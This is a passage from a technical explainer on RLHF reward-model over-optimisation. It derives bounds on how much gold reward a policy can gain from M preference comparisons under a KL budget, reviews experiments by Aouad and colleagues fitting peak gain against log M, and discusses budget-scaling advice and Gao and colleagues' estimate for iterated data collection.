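They derive it in a simplified model. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and normal with mean μ and variance σ². Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The dataset records which response is better in each of M pairs, and whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy is equally ignorant of the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The updated policy may use the dataset in any way it likes, which means that the upper bound holds for every method of training a proxy. It has two parts:

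G_v ≤ σ√(2ε)  and  G_v ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM))

The first part follows from the usual Donsker-Varadhan argument. Under the reference policy, the choice of response is independent of the rewards, so the reward of the chosen response satisfies ψ(t) ≤ σ²t²/2.

The second part limits what the data can reveal. At most 2M responses appear in the M pairs, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. Every other response still has an expected reward of μ, so choosing it brings no expected gain. The total gain is therefore at most the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of reward minus μ among the suitable compared responses, or zero if none is positive. Since the exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials,

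E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·exp(σ²t²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(σ²t²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, t·E[Z] is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Dividing by t gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + σ²t/2, and the best t yields the second bound. In that bound, log(1 + 2pM) takes the place of the KL budget in nats. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, it equals 13.3 nats, so the gain is at most 5.2σ. With a tenth of the data, the limit is still 4.7σ.

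Aouad and colleagues show that a similar gain is achievable. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which requires at most M comparisons and gives the complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of up to exp(ε) suitable responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one. The policy's divergence is at most ε, and its gain is that of best-of-n, where n is the group size. The group cannot be larger than the number of suitable ranked responses, about p√(2M), so for large budgets and datasets the gain approaches σ√(2·min(ε, log(p√(2M)))).

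The upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of about √2 when data is the limiting factor, because log √M is half of log M. The same law holds when labels are noisy, with a constant that depends on the noise, but the policy then ranks responses by the fraction of comparisons they win.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n or exponential tilting, and recorded the highest gain in gold reward at any optimisation strength. With noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variance in this peak gain. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1%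 for M.

These results are good evidence that the benefit of data grows roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. In the same test, log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. Each fit used ten models and two free parameters, and log M only doubles over the range tested, so the two curves have nearly the same shape. The statistical comparison did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The fits cover only the peak gain, so they do not test the combined formula in M and ε.

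The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 extra nats or, for best-of-n, about ten times as many samples. Developers can use this rule to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose the first one. They don't know p, and the two bounds determine the useful number of nats only to within a factor of two. Aouad and colleagues add that a faster-growing budget risks over-optimisation, but their theorem shows only that the gain stops growing. In their construction, the proxy is the best estimate of the true reward given the data, so its average error is zero for every policy that uses the data, and a larger budget never does harm.

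The model also leaves out generalisation. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third, and a policy could gain nothing from responses outside the data. In the experiment, all the test prompts were new, so the gains came from the proxies' ability to generalise. The parameter p is a rough substitute for this ability. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed, with longer tails towards low scores in the four prompts the team examined. The team used the gold model in place of people, and reweighted or selected sampled responses instead of training policies.

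Finally, all the comparisons in the model are fixed in advance, whereas developers often collect new ones from the latest policy. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons. They assumed that α and β stay the same and that √KL adds up across rounds, as it does when successive updates push in the same direction. Under these assumptions, dividing a total distance d into k rounds with a fresh proxy for each adds β·d·log k to the gold reward. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail when the rounds become very short.
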